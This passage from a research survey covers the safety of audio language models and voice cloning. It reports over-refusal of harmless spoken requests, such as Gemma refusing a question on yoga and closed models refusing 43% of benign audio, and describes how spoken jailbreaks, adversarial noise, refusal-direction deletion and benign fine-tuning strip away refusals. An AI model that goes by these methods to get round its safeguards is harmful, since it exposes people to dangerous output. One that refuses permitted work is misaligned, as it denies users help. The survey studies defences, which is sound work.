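$$\text{block if } s_k \geq \tau_k \text{ and } c_\ell \geq \tau_\ell$$

The thresholds $\tau_k$ and $\tau_\ell$ set the confidence each detector must reach. With such a rule, a service can block sexual content in a child's voice or misinformation in a politician's voice without blocking all speech in those voices.

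On speech recordings, Kang and colleagues report that AudioGuard identified both the sound risk and the content risk correctly 83.2% of the time, compared with 35.7% for Gemini 3. This gap may not reflect an equally large difference in blocking, because a judge that recognised the harmful words but missed a celebrity's voice would count as wrong even if it would have blocked the recording. The benchmark also keeps only unsafe examples that existing transcript filters had missed, which makes those filters look weak.

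Some of the figures are inconsistent too. On one set of realistic voice-generation cases, the sound detector alone scored 79.0% and the full system scored 89.0%, but the full system can't score higher than the sound detector if a correct result requires both labels to be right.

An audio language model can also judge safety from audio without a transcript. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) found that such judges respond to prosody even when masking makes the words unintelligible, but the effect differed between models and did not reliably improve their judgments.

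### Closed models and commercial voice modes

Closed models refuse plain harmful requests more often than open models on average, but refusal rates differ more between developers than between these two groups. In JALMBench, GPT-4o-Audio gave harmful answers to 3.3% of plain spoken requests and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 5.7%. Two open models, Qwen2-Audio (7.3%) and DiVA (7.7%), had rates close to these, while other open models ranged from 13% to 59%. The strongest attack in the benchmark also worked on GPT-4o-Audio.

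*AHELM* (2025) found that OpenAI's audio models refused spoken jailbreaks far more often than Google's. On jailbreaks that researchers had designed for GPT-4o, versions of GPT-4o Audio refused 97.8% to 99.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53.3%, about the same as the open Qwen2.5-Omni (51.1%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 28.9%. OpenAI may have trained its models against these attacks, which were already public. Transcribing the recordings with Whisper and passing the text to GPT-4o gave a refusal rate of 98.9%, so transcribing first had no clear benefit on this test.

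Closed models also refused more of the harmless recordings in AOR-Bench. The seven closed models refused 43% on average, and the five open ones refused 28%. Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, both open, had the best balance between refusing harmful speech and answering harmless speech.

The researchers tested models through programming interfaces or on their own computers, without all the protections of a consumer product. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the protections around ChatGPT's current voice models, which can listen and speak at the same time. Automatic checks run on both sides of the conversation in real time and can redirect or interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message or end the call.

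The card compares GPT-Live-1 with the earlier Advanced Voice Mode on a safety score with a maximum of 1. For requests about illicit behaviour, the score rose from 0.74 to 0.97 on prompts from real users and from 0.63 to 0.97 on synthetic speech. For self-harm, it rose from 0.89 to 0.96 on real prompts and from 0.72 to 0.98 on synthetic speech. The score for emotional reliance on real prompts fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a drop that OpenAI says is not statistically significant.

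These scores overstate the general improvement because OpenAI built the real-user tests around cases that the older models had handled poorly. Any new model would probably do better on its predecessor's failures. OpenAI also states that the scores do not represent safety in normal use.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported anecdotal evidence that poor audio quality, background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour. Internal and external testers tried altered audio again on GPT-Live, with the outer protections switched off. OpenAI says later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, but the card gives no attack success rate for altered audio.

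Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (March 2026) refers readers to the earlier Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations, and its card for the Gemini 3.5 audio models (August 2026) refers them to that same card for safety policies.

The GPT-Live card also omits how often the model refuses harmless requests, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better judgement and how much from refusing more often.

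## Whether refusal training on text carries over to speech

Most of an audio language model's refusal behavior comes from the text model inside it, which developers train to refuse harmful written requests before attaching an audio encoder. A spoken request reaches the text model as vectors that don't correspond to written words, so the earlier safety training might not apply to it. Researchers have tested this by locating what controls refusals of written requests and checking whether it also controls refusals of spoken ones.

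### The refusal direction in text models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the answer. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation on the harmless set from the average on the harmful set. Aparin and colleagues used the same kind of mean difference to steer Whisper.

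The refusal direction was the candidate that best stopped refusals when deleted and caused them when added, without changing much else. Deleting it at every layer made the models answer many harmful requests they had refused before. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

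Later work on text models complicates this account. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, families of directions can each control refusal, and harmfulness has a separate direction. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, but steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

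### Removing the direction from spoken requests

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, applied the method to speech. They used a synthetic voice to record 588 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Omni, whose text model has 28 layers. They measured its leaning towards refusal from the scores $z_t$ of the first output token:

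$$G = \log\sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_t} - \log\sum_{t\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_t}$$

The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains tokens that open refusals, such as "I'm" and "Sorry", and $\mathcal{C}$ contains tokens that open compliant answers, such as "Sure" and "Here". A positive margin $G$ means the model leans towards refusing.

Foo and Lee computed a direction for each layer at the last position of the prompt. They then deleted it from one layer at a time, at every position, and tested the model on 238 harmful requests from four held-out categories. For the projector, they computed the direction from activations averaged over the audio frames.

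| Where they deleted the direction | Change in the refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.01 |
| Projector, 16 directions | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Deleting the direction at layer 16 lowered the average margin from 6.85 to just below zero. Deleting random directions changed it by at most 0.02. Adding the layer 16 direction to harmless spoken requests raised their margin by 7.24.

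Foo and Lee also typed the same requests into Qwen2.5-Omni's text model and computed a second direction. Deleting this text direction while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of deleting the speech direction. Deleting the speech direction while the model read typed requests had 73% of the effect of deleting the text direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76. Shared wording doesn't fully explain these results, because the effect was still 75% as large on 47 spoken requests reworded to share few words with the originals.

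Refusals of speech and text therefore depend on much the same direction in this model. But the text direction was extracted after audio training, so the test doesn't show whether that training changed it. DeSTA2.5 provides better evidence that refusal carries over from text, because its text model stayed frozen during audio training and DeSTA2.5 still refused 87% of harmful spoken requests. However, DeSTA2.5 also receives a transcript of the speech, and may be responding to that rather than to the audio.

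The size of the effect depends on the harmless requests used for comparison. Foo and Lee generated these from templates but used natural commands for the harmful requests, so the direction partly reflects differences in phrasing. With naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank to −1.79, still far larger than the −0.03 at layer 8. At layer 8, the direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but deleting it had little effect. Safety auditors who relied on probes could therefore pick the wrong layer.

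The audio pathway may still matter even though the effect at the projector is small. One projector vector covers a fraction of a second, whereas the harmfulness of a request usually depends on the whole sentence. In a test on 16 recordings, replacing the encoder's entire output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7.

In four other models, deletion also had its largest effects in the middle or late layers of the text model. The last column of the table gives the share of refusals that became harmful answers.

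| Model | Harmful requests refused at first | Change in the margin | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral Mini | 60% | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | −6.03 | 0% |

For Audio Flamingo 3, Foo and Lee computed and tested the direction on the same 41 requests, so its change in margin isn't comparable with the others. Similar changes in margin had very different effects on the models' answers. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with margins of 13.1 and 8.2, so they probably still favoured refusal after the deletion. This explanation is tentative because Foo and Lee measured the margins and the answers in separate runs.

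### SARSteer

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) concluded in *SARSteer* that vectors computed from speech cannot make a model refuse. They tested two such vectors on 250 harmful spoken questions and judged the full answers. The first vector was the average activation for harmless questions minus the average for harmful ones. The second was the average for harmful questions the model refused minus the average for those it answered. On Qwen2-Audio, the attack success rate rose from 51.6% to 84.0% with the first vector and to 90.8% with the second.

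Work on text models would predict the first result, because that vector points from harmful to harmless, the opposite of Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. Adding it therefore makes a harmful request resemble one the model would answer. If anything, the result shows that vectors computed from speech can steer a model.

The second vector is a fairer test because it should promote refusal. It raised attack success on four of five models and lowered it only on Voxtral Mini, from 34.0% to 26.8%. The increases may occur because the questions a model refuses differ in subject from those it answers, so the vector reflects subject matter as well as refusal. For Qwen3-Omni, which gave harmful answers to only 7.2% of questions, one of the two averages was probably computed from only a few recordings.

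Lin and colleagues instead blame how the model represents speech. In Qwen2-Audio, the representations of harmful and harmless typed questions overlap in early layers and separate later, while those of spoken questions are separate from the start. But this early separation may come from differences between the recordings rather than from harmfulness, since the model has had little chance to interpret the questions by then.

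Their remedy takes the vector from text while leaving the audio unchanged:

1. Run the model on 100 harmful spoken questions with the usual written prompt, then again with "I cannot assist with that." added to the prompt. At each layer, the average difference $\mathbf{v}$ reflects only the added refusal.
2. Find the ten directions along which activations for 100 harmless spoken questions vary most, and remove them from $\mathbf{v}$, which leaves $\mathbf{v}_{\perp}$.
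3. Add $0.1\,\mathbf{v}_{\perp}$ to the activations at each layer for every request.

The second step is there to protect harmless requests. Leaving it out gave similar attack success but more wrongful refusals.

SARSteer lowered the attack success rate from 51.6% to 10.8% on Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 10.0% on Kimi-Audio. For other models, the table compares SARSteer with AdaShield, a cautionary prompt adapted from work on images. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the refusal rate on benign requests.

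| Model | No defence | SARSteer | AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% / 0.0% | 31.2% / 0.8% | 25.2% / 54.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% / 1.0% | 5.2% / 1.6% | 3.6% / 55.2% |
| Voxtral Mini | 34.0% / 0.4% | 30.0% / 0.8% | 2.4% / 54.0% |

SARSteer rarely blocks harmless questions, even ones worded much like harmful ones, but its benefit on these models is modest. Judging by the reported scores, it reduced Voxtral Mini's refusals of harmful questions from 43.2% to 39.2%. The attack success rates are probably somewhat too high throughout. When people checked 500 answers, they found that the automatic judge had flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones as harmful. These were typically refusals followed by advice on prevention.

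Refusal directions from text also work on images and video, according to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026). The directions made models refuse safe inputs there too, until the researchers shifted the activations to correct for the difference between text and images.

### When harmless audio training weakens refusals

Companies often fine-tune an audio language model on their own recordings. This can weaken its refusals even if every recording is harmless. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) found this effect in three models. In the worst case, Kimi-Audio's attack success rate rose from 4.6% to 87.1%.

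To separate the effect of audio from that of the content, they trained two of the models on the same factual questions, either as recordings or as transcripts. They then tested both versions on 520 harmful spoken requests.

| Model | Attack success before training | After audio training | After text training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 20.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 9.4% | 16.4% |

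Training on audio weakened refusals more than training on text did in Audio Flamingo 3, but less in Qwen2.5-Omni. Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model connects its encoder to its text model. They argue that Audio Flamingo 3's projector compresses speech into a region far from text, where refusals are weak because safety training never covered it, and that training on audio weakens them further while training on text does not affect that region. In Qwen2.5-Omni, they argue, the encoder's output reaches the text model almost unchanged and overlaps with text, so training on text disturbs the model's refusals more directly.

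This account is plausible, but it is based on two models that also differ in their original training and fine-tuning settings. Qwen2.5-Omni also has a projector, which Foo and Lee tested. The results can also be erratic. When Roh and colleagues trained Kimi-Audio on random selections of a quarter, half and three quarters of the questions, attack success was 5.4%, 2.9% and 32.7%, respectively.

Measurements along the refusal direction support the account better for Audio Flamingo 3 than for Qwen2.5-Omni. In Audio Flamingo 3, the average activation along that direction at layer 26 fell from about 186 to 34 after audio training but stayed near its original value after text training. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it fell from about 310 to 37 after audio training and to 42 after text training. The activations were therefore almost equal, even though attack success was much higher after text training. The direction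 is also unreliable for Qwen2.5-Omni because it was computed by comparing 519 refused requests with only one that the model answered.

Roh and colleagues tested two main safeguards. The first was to fine-tune only on recordings whose representations lie far from those of harmful requests. This kept Audio Flamingo 3 at or below its original attack success rate, but Qwen2.5-Omni still became less safe in most tests. The second was a system prompt instructing the model to refuse harmful requests. It cut the attack success rate from 65.6% to 0% in a fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, from 24.4% to 0% in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.1% to 0.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni.

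The prompt's success suggests that the models can still recognise harmful requests after they have stopped refusing them. But Roh and colleagues tested it only on harmful requests, and in Feng and colleagues' comparison, a similar prompt made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests.

### Safety training on speech

Training on safe answers can also make a model easier to attack or cause it to refuse harmless questions. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, fine-tuned three generations of Qwen models on 1,400 spoken questions with safe answers, including refusals. The success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni using spoken questions with a written prompt rose from 10.0% to 34.0%. Another version of the training taught the models to switch to a refusal partway through an answer. Qwen-Audio refused 85.5% of harmless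 questions after this training.

Their own method trains the activations instead of the answers. It uses 700 harmful spoken questions and 700 harmless rewrites, such as befriending cats instead of killing them. To get a target, they run the harmful questions with a written note asking for a refusal, subtract the average activation for the harmless questions, and keep the entries that most raise the score of "I", the usual first word of a refusal. The result is a vector $\mathbf{s}$. If $\mathbf{h}_0(x)$ is the original last-layer activation for question $x$, training minimises

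$$\sum_{x}\lVert \mathbf{h}_{\theta}(x) - (\mathbf{h}_0(x) \pm \mathbf{s})\rVert_2^2 + \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2^2$$

The sign is plus for harmful questions and minus for harmless ones. The last term limits how far the weights $\theta$ move from their original values $\theta_0$. The table gives results for spoken questions with a written prompt, before and after training.

| Model | Attack success rate | Benign refusal rate | Conversation score out of 10 |
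|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.7% → 7.5% | 1.1% → 2.5% | 6.03 → 5.43 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.1% → 5.9% | 1.3% → 2.1% | 6.86 → 6.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.0% → 2.1% | 1.7% → 2.2% | 5.59 → 5.53 |

Training takes only about 35 minutes on two A100 processors. The need for matched spoken questions may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. When Lin and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2-Audio with their smaller set of 100 harmful questions, the attack success rate did not fall (51.6% before and 52.4% after). Yang, Qu and colleagues tested only plain harmful questions, and they acknowledge that jailbreaks and computed noise may still work.

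### Repairing noise-sensitive neurons

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) changes a model's activations while it runs, to defend against noise computed to make it comply with harmful spoken requests. With full access to the models, the researchers added such noise to recordings and made Qwen2-Audio comply with 79.5% of harmful requests and LLaMA-Omni with 91.7%. Adding random noise to the same recordings had no such effect.

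To find the neurons that carry the disturbance, they compare the feed-forward layers on an attacked recording and a clean one. Suppose a neuron's output at position $t$ is $c_t$ on the clean recording and $d_t$ on the attacked one. Its sensitivity $s$ is the average size of the change over all $T$ positions:

$$s = \frac{|d_1 - c_1| + \dots + |d_T - c_T|}{T}$$

The defence then replaces the values of the most sensitive neurons with the values they take on a clean recording. In practice no clean original exists, so a denoising program has to approximate one. The table shows results for Qwen2-Audio.

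| Defence | Attacks stopped | Usefulness out of 10 | Word error rate, clean LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.64% |
| Denoising the recording | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.40% |
| Patching 10% of neurons in the encoder | 99.9% | 6.41 | 2.86% |
| Patching 5% of neurons in the text model | 96.3% | 6.80 | 3.15% |
| Patching 20% of neurons in the text model | 99.1% | 6.83 | 3.66% |

Patching the text model seems to stop nearly all attacks without making the answers less useful, but Djanibekov and colleagues measured safety and usefulness in different set-ups. For the safety tests, they patched in activations from the clean originals, which a real defender wouldn't have. They used denoised copies only for the usefulness and transcription tests. Denoising alone stops 99.2% of attacks, so patching from denoised copies may work too, but they didn't test this. The method also needs three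 runs of the model per request, plus the denoising.

The study counts an attack as successful if the answer contains phrases such as "Sure" or "Here is" and no standard refusal, so garbled output counts as safe. The rule may also miss harmful answers. Under it, LLaMA-Omni had an attack success rate of 0% on clean speech, yet Foo and Lee dropped the model from their study because it refused almost nothing.

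### Unfamiliar input or misheard words

Refusals are not always weaker in speech than in text. In the JALMBench comparison, LLaMA-Omni accounted for nearly all of the gap between the two. Before Yang, Qu and colleagues retrained it, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 10.9% of typed questions and 6.2% of questions in speech alone. The rate was 28.1% when a written prompt accompanied the spoken question. Splitting a request between text and audio may therefore weaken refusals more than speech alone does. This may have affected Lin and colleagues' results, since all their questions came with a written prompt.

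When a model gives harmful answers more often to speech than to text, one explanation is that speech produces activations that text safety training never covered. Another is that the model mishears the request and doesn't recognise it as harmful.

SPIRIT offers some evidence of mishearing. Whisper large-v3 got 6% to 17% of words wrong on the attacked recordings, depending on the subject, compared with at most 4% under moderate random noise. The errors often fell on the sensitive words, and in one transcript "bomb" became "van". An answer that began "Sure, here is how to build a van" would count as a successful attack, so mishearing may inflate the reported success rates. It can't explain every success, because several published answers address the original request.

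Mishearing is also a poor explanation for harmful answers in general, since a model has to understand a request to fulfil it. LLaMA-Omni, for example, must have understood most of the spoken requests in JALMBench it failed to refuse.

The training experiment with Audio Flamingo 3 favours the first explanation. The words were the same in both conditions and the encoder was frozen, yet only audio training weakened refusals of speech. Foo and Lee's results rule out an extreme version of that explanation, at least for Qwen2.5-Omni, because the text direction works almost perfectly on speech. In a milder version, which remains possible, a spoken request activates the refusal direction less strongly than the same request in writing. Researchers could test this by measuring how strongly each request activates the direction in speech and in text.

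A more direct test would give a model each request as text, as speech, and as the model's own transcript of that speech, entered as text. If the model refuses the original text but answers both the speech and the transcript, it probably transcribed the speech incorrectly. If it refuses both texts and answers only the speech, it recognized the words but its refusal training did not carry over to speech.

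Existing studies come close to this design. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) compares typed requests with the same words in neutral and emotional speech. *RedVox* (2026) uses recordings of real people, which matters because Foo and Lee used only synthetic voices. It also adds a short typed question to each recording so that the model is less likely to misunderstand. Yang, Chun and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 49.8% of harmless requests in a male voice and 41.8% in a female voice, even though the words were the same. Transcripts would also help explain this difference.

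The right remedy depends on why the model fails to refuse. Better recognition or denoising would help with misheard requests. If the problem is unfamiliar input, developers could train refusals on speech or make the model represent speech more like text. The second option can hurt performance if taken too far, according to *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026). The version of its model whose speech activations most resembled text did worse than a less closely matched version, both on tasks about the words and on tasks about the voice.

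## How voice cloning works and what harm it does

Voice cloning uses a sample of a person's voice to generate new speech in that voice. It can give people who have lost their speech a synthetic voice close to their own. But a cloned voice can deceive relatives or voters, or get past a bank's security system.

### Copying a voice from a short sample

One way to clone a voice is to convert a recording of it into a speaker vector, which is a single list of numbers. A speaker encoder produces the vector, and the speech generator receives it along with the text. Developers can train the encoder to judge whether two recordings come from the same person. If it is trained to match recordings of one person from different occasions, it may learn to discard the speaker's mood and the sound of the room. According to Wang and colleagues, systems that use speaker vectors did well with speakers like those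 in their training data but less well with others.

VALL-E (2023) instead continues the sample's codec tokens. For the first row of tokens, the probability of the new speech $\mathbf{c}$ is

$$p(\mathbf{c}\mid\mathbf{x},\tilde{\mathbf{c}})=\prod_{t}p(c_t\mid c_{<t},\tilde{\mathbf{c}},\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\tilde{\mathbf{c}}$ holds the sample's tokens, and $\mathbf{x}$ holds the phonemes of both the sample and the new sentence. Each new token depends on the sample and on the speech generated so far. This network needs no separate training to clone voices, because the start of any training recording serves as a sample for the rest of it. The tokens also carry the speaker's emotion and the echo of the room, so VALL-E can reproduce those too.

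Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of speech from more than 7,000 people, whereas earlier systems had used at most 600 hours. Its successor, *VALL-E 2* (2024), also clones voices from three-second samples, and its developers describe it as the first system of this kind to match human speech.

Commercial products can now clone a voice from a short sample as well. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) cloned the voices of public figures with Cartesia's Sonic 3, using recordings that averaged about 12 seconds. The recordings came from YouTube interviews and podcasts, so anyone who has spoken in a public video may already have supplied enough audio to clone their voice.

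### Changing the speaker with one matrix

Voice conversion keeps the words and timing of a recording but changes the speaker. *LinearVC* (Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) does this with a single matrix, and the result also helps show how the speech model WavLM represents a voice.

They took vectors from WavLM's sixth layer for 2.7 minutes of speech from each of two people. They matched each frame from the source speaker with the most similar frame from the target speaker, which tends to pair the same speech sounds. If the rows of $X$ are the source frames and the rows of $Y$ are their matches, the method finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

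$$\lVert Y - XW\rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of squared errors over all frames and dimensions. To convert a new recording, the method multiplies every frame by $W$ and passes the results to a vocoder. Listeners rated the converted speech about as close to the target speaker's voice as speech from SoundStorm, a large model that generates speech by continuing a sample of a few seconds.

Kamper and colleagues then restricted what the matrix could do. They tested the converted speech by using a speaker verification program to distinguish it from the target's real speech. The equal error rate is the program's error rate when it accepts converted clips as often as it rejects real ones, and a rate of 50% means it cannot tell them apart.

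| Change to WavLM's vectors | Word error rate | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (real speech) | 4.1% | not applicable |
| Adding one fixed vector | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Rotation and reflection only | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Any matrix | 5.4% | 31.8% |

They conclude that words and speaker identity occupy distinct subspaces, in line with the separate speaker and phoneme directions that probes had found. But the table suggests that a speaker's identity also affects how the phonemes are arranged relative to one another. If each vector were simply a phoneme part plus a speaker part, adding the difference between the two speakers would complete the conversion. Adding a vector changed the voice without making it much like the target's, while a rotation can correct most of the difference in arrangement. The earlier work on directions averaged each speaker's frames, which would hide this effect. Because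 of the effect, subtracting a speaker's average vector is also unlikely to make a recording anonymous.

In a second experiment, Kamper and colleagues estimated how many dimensions each kind of information needs. They factored the matched frames of many speakers into shared content and a separate matrix for each speaker. With 16 dimensions, the character error rate stayed below 4%, but the voices were poor copies. Good conversion needed about 100 dimensions, and above 200 the match became worse, probably because some of the source speaker's voice remained. Whisper-small transcribed the speech for this test, and its decoder may have filled in some unclear words, so content may need more than 16 dimensions.

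*SSL-GMMVC* (2026) replaces the single matrix with several, each suited to a different region of the vector space. Its premise is that one matrix cannot adapt to differences between groups of speech sounds.

### Chatbots that imitate their users

A conversational model can clone a voice without being asked. While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI observed rare cases in which the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice. The 2024 system card doesn't explain why, but the way VALL-E works suggests a reason. OpenAI sets GPT-4o's voice with a sample in the system message, so a conversation contains at least two voices that the model could continue, the assistant's and the user's.

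OpenAI trained the model to use only preset voices created with voice actors. A separate classifier compares the output with the chosen voice as the model speaks and ends the conversation if they don't match. In internal tests, the classifier caught 100% of "meaningful deviations", which included other preset voices, voices copied from the prompt and recordings of various people. Its precision, the share of blocks that were justified, was 96% in English and 95% in other languages.

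The precision in everyday use could be much lower, because imitation is rare. If half of the test clips were in the wrong voice, a precision of 96% would mean that the classifier wrongly blocked about 4% of the correct clips. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, the classifier would wrongly end about 40 conversations for each one it rightly ended. OpenAI doesn't report the mix of clips in its test, so the true figure may be far better. However, OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the check ends more non-English conversations than necessary.

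This safeguard suits an assistant with a few approved voices, but a company that sells voice cloning can't use it the same way because its customers want new voices.

### Whether listeners can tell

In listening studies, people judge either whether two recordings come from the same person or whether one recording is real. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) ran both tests in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, using two recorded responses from each. In the identity test, 304 listeners compared pairs of clips without knowing that some were synthetic. Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real.

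*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) also used ElevenLabs, but with about four minutes of speech per speaker. In each experiment, 50 listeners judged 40 real and 40 synthetic voices, except in the last, where all 80 voices were synthetic. Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on whether two recordings came from the same person.

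| Judgment | Real recordings | Clones |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | 100% | 83% |
| "Same person", Tang and Groh | 69% | 59% |
| "Real", Barrington and colleagues | 67% | 39% |
| "Human", Lavan and colleagues, real voices and clones | 62% | 58% |
| "Human", Lavan and colleagues, other AI voices included | 72% | 70% |

In the first two rows, listeners compared a real recording with either another real recording or a clone of the same speaker. They heard the clone as a different person in 41% of responses, the figure Tang and Groh emphasise, and heard two real recordings of one speaker as different people in 31%, so cloning accounts for only about ten percentage points of the 41%. Tang and Groh's real recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, where a person's voice varies. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips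 for one dataset, which probably made matching easier.

For judgments of whether a voice is real, the measure $d'$ separates skill from a general tendency to answer "human":

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of real voices that listeners call human, $F$ is the share of clones they call human, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a normal curve. A score of zero means listeners cannot tell clones from real voices. Lavan and colleagues report an average of 0.10 for the test with only real voices and clones. The averages from Barrington and colleagues imply about 0.7, which is still weak. The longer samples in the later study may have produced better clones. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from all the recordings, real and cloned, removing cues that listeners might use on an ordinary call.

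Other results vary just as much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that accuracy in many earlier studies was between 60% and 80%. In one of them, people who knew a professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time. A preregistered experiment in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people performed above chance. Brief training doesn't seem to help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, it changed listeners' brain responses but not their accuracy.

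In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners heard the opening lines of scam calls and correctly identified whether the voice was human or AI only 37.5% of the time. The experiment used just two human speakers and two stock AI voices, not clones, so the score may reflect those four voices more than people's general ability.

The identity test is more realistic for fraud, because a victim usually doesn't expect a synthetic voice. But about 78% of the judgments in *VIPBench* came from listeners who did not identify the speaker. The results don't show how often parents would accept a clone of their own child's voice, which is more familiar to them but may sound tearful and be distorted by a bad phone line.

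### Fraud and impersonation

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that a magician made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. The political consultant behind the call was fined $6 million, and the company that transmitted it was fined $1 million.

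Impostors have also posed as senior US officials since at least 2023, according to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, an alert from December 2025. They send texts and AI-generated voice messages, move the conversation to an encrypted app, and ask for authentication codes, copies of passports or money transfers. The FBI recommends that families agree on a secret word to verify one another's identity. The alert doesn't include figures for how many people received such messages or lost money.

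The FBI complaint centre's annual report for 2025 was its first to include a section on AI. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 22,364 AI-related complaints and nearly $893 million in losses. That is about 4% of all losses reported to the centre. Older adults lost $352 million of it, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

Most of the reported losses from AI-assisted fraud have no clear link to cloned voices. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million to investment scams, which can use fake videos, profiles or documents instead. It attributes just over $5 million to distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble.

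These figures may be far too low. The FBI says that AI-related losses could be understated, and victims who never suspect a cloned voice have no reason to mention one. Many victims don't report the scam. Based on a survey, Gallup estimates that US adults lost $68 billion to scams of all kinds in 2025, more than four times the record $15.9 billion in reported losses cited in Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026).

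Some complaints may also blame AI wrongly. In the experiment by Bhatti and colleagues, most listeners mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI, and a fraud victim could make the same mistake about a human impostor. The FBI's *IC3 brochure* lists $797.9 million in losses from government impersonation but doesn't separate cloned voices from ordinary callers or emails. The official figures therefore can't show how much cloning has added to older kinds of fraud.

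### Voices as passwords

Some banks use a customer's voice to confirm their identity. Tang and Groh argue that a system trained only to recognise speakers would probably accept clones, including some that a human listener would think were a different person. They did not test a bank's system.

*LinearVC* offers indirect evidence about whether converted speech could fool a bank's speaker verification. On its final test set, the verification program had an equal error rate of 33.6%, meaning it could be set to accept about a third of the converted clips and reject about a third of the real speaker's clips. A bank couldn't turn away that many customers, and loosening the setting to admit them would let in more converted speech. However, real systems may have additional protection, and the test used clean audiobook recordings instead of phone calls.

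Tang and Groh suggest adding a model trained on listeners' judgments, which could flag clones that sound wrong to people. The model would miss convincing clones and might also reject many real customers, since listeners often failed to match two genuine recordings of the same person.

### Consent checks at cloning companies

A cloning company can try to prevent misuse by confirming that the speaker has agreed to it. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six popular services lacked basic safeguards against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), the researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required them to declare, by ticking a box or similar, that they had the right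 to use the voice.

The other two companies asked for more. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the researchers got past this by playing existing audio from a computer, NBC Miami reports. Descript required the speaker to read a specific consent statement. That is harder to fake from old recordings, but someone could clone the voice using a service with weaker checks and have the clone read the statement.

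The test dates from early 2025, and the companies may have changed their procedures since. Consumer Reports recommends a technical check of the speaker's consent and stronger enforcement of consumer protection law. A consent check on a company's website can't stop someone who runs a downloadable generator such as Qwen3-TTS on their own computer.

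## Detecting, marking and blocking cloned voices

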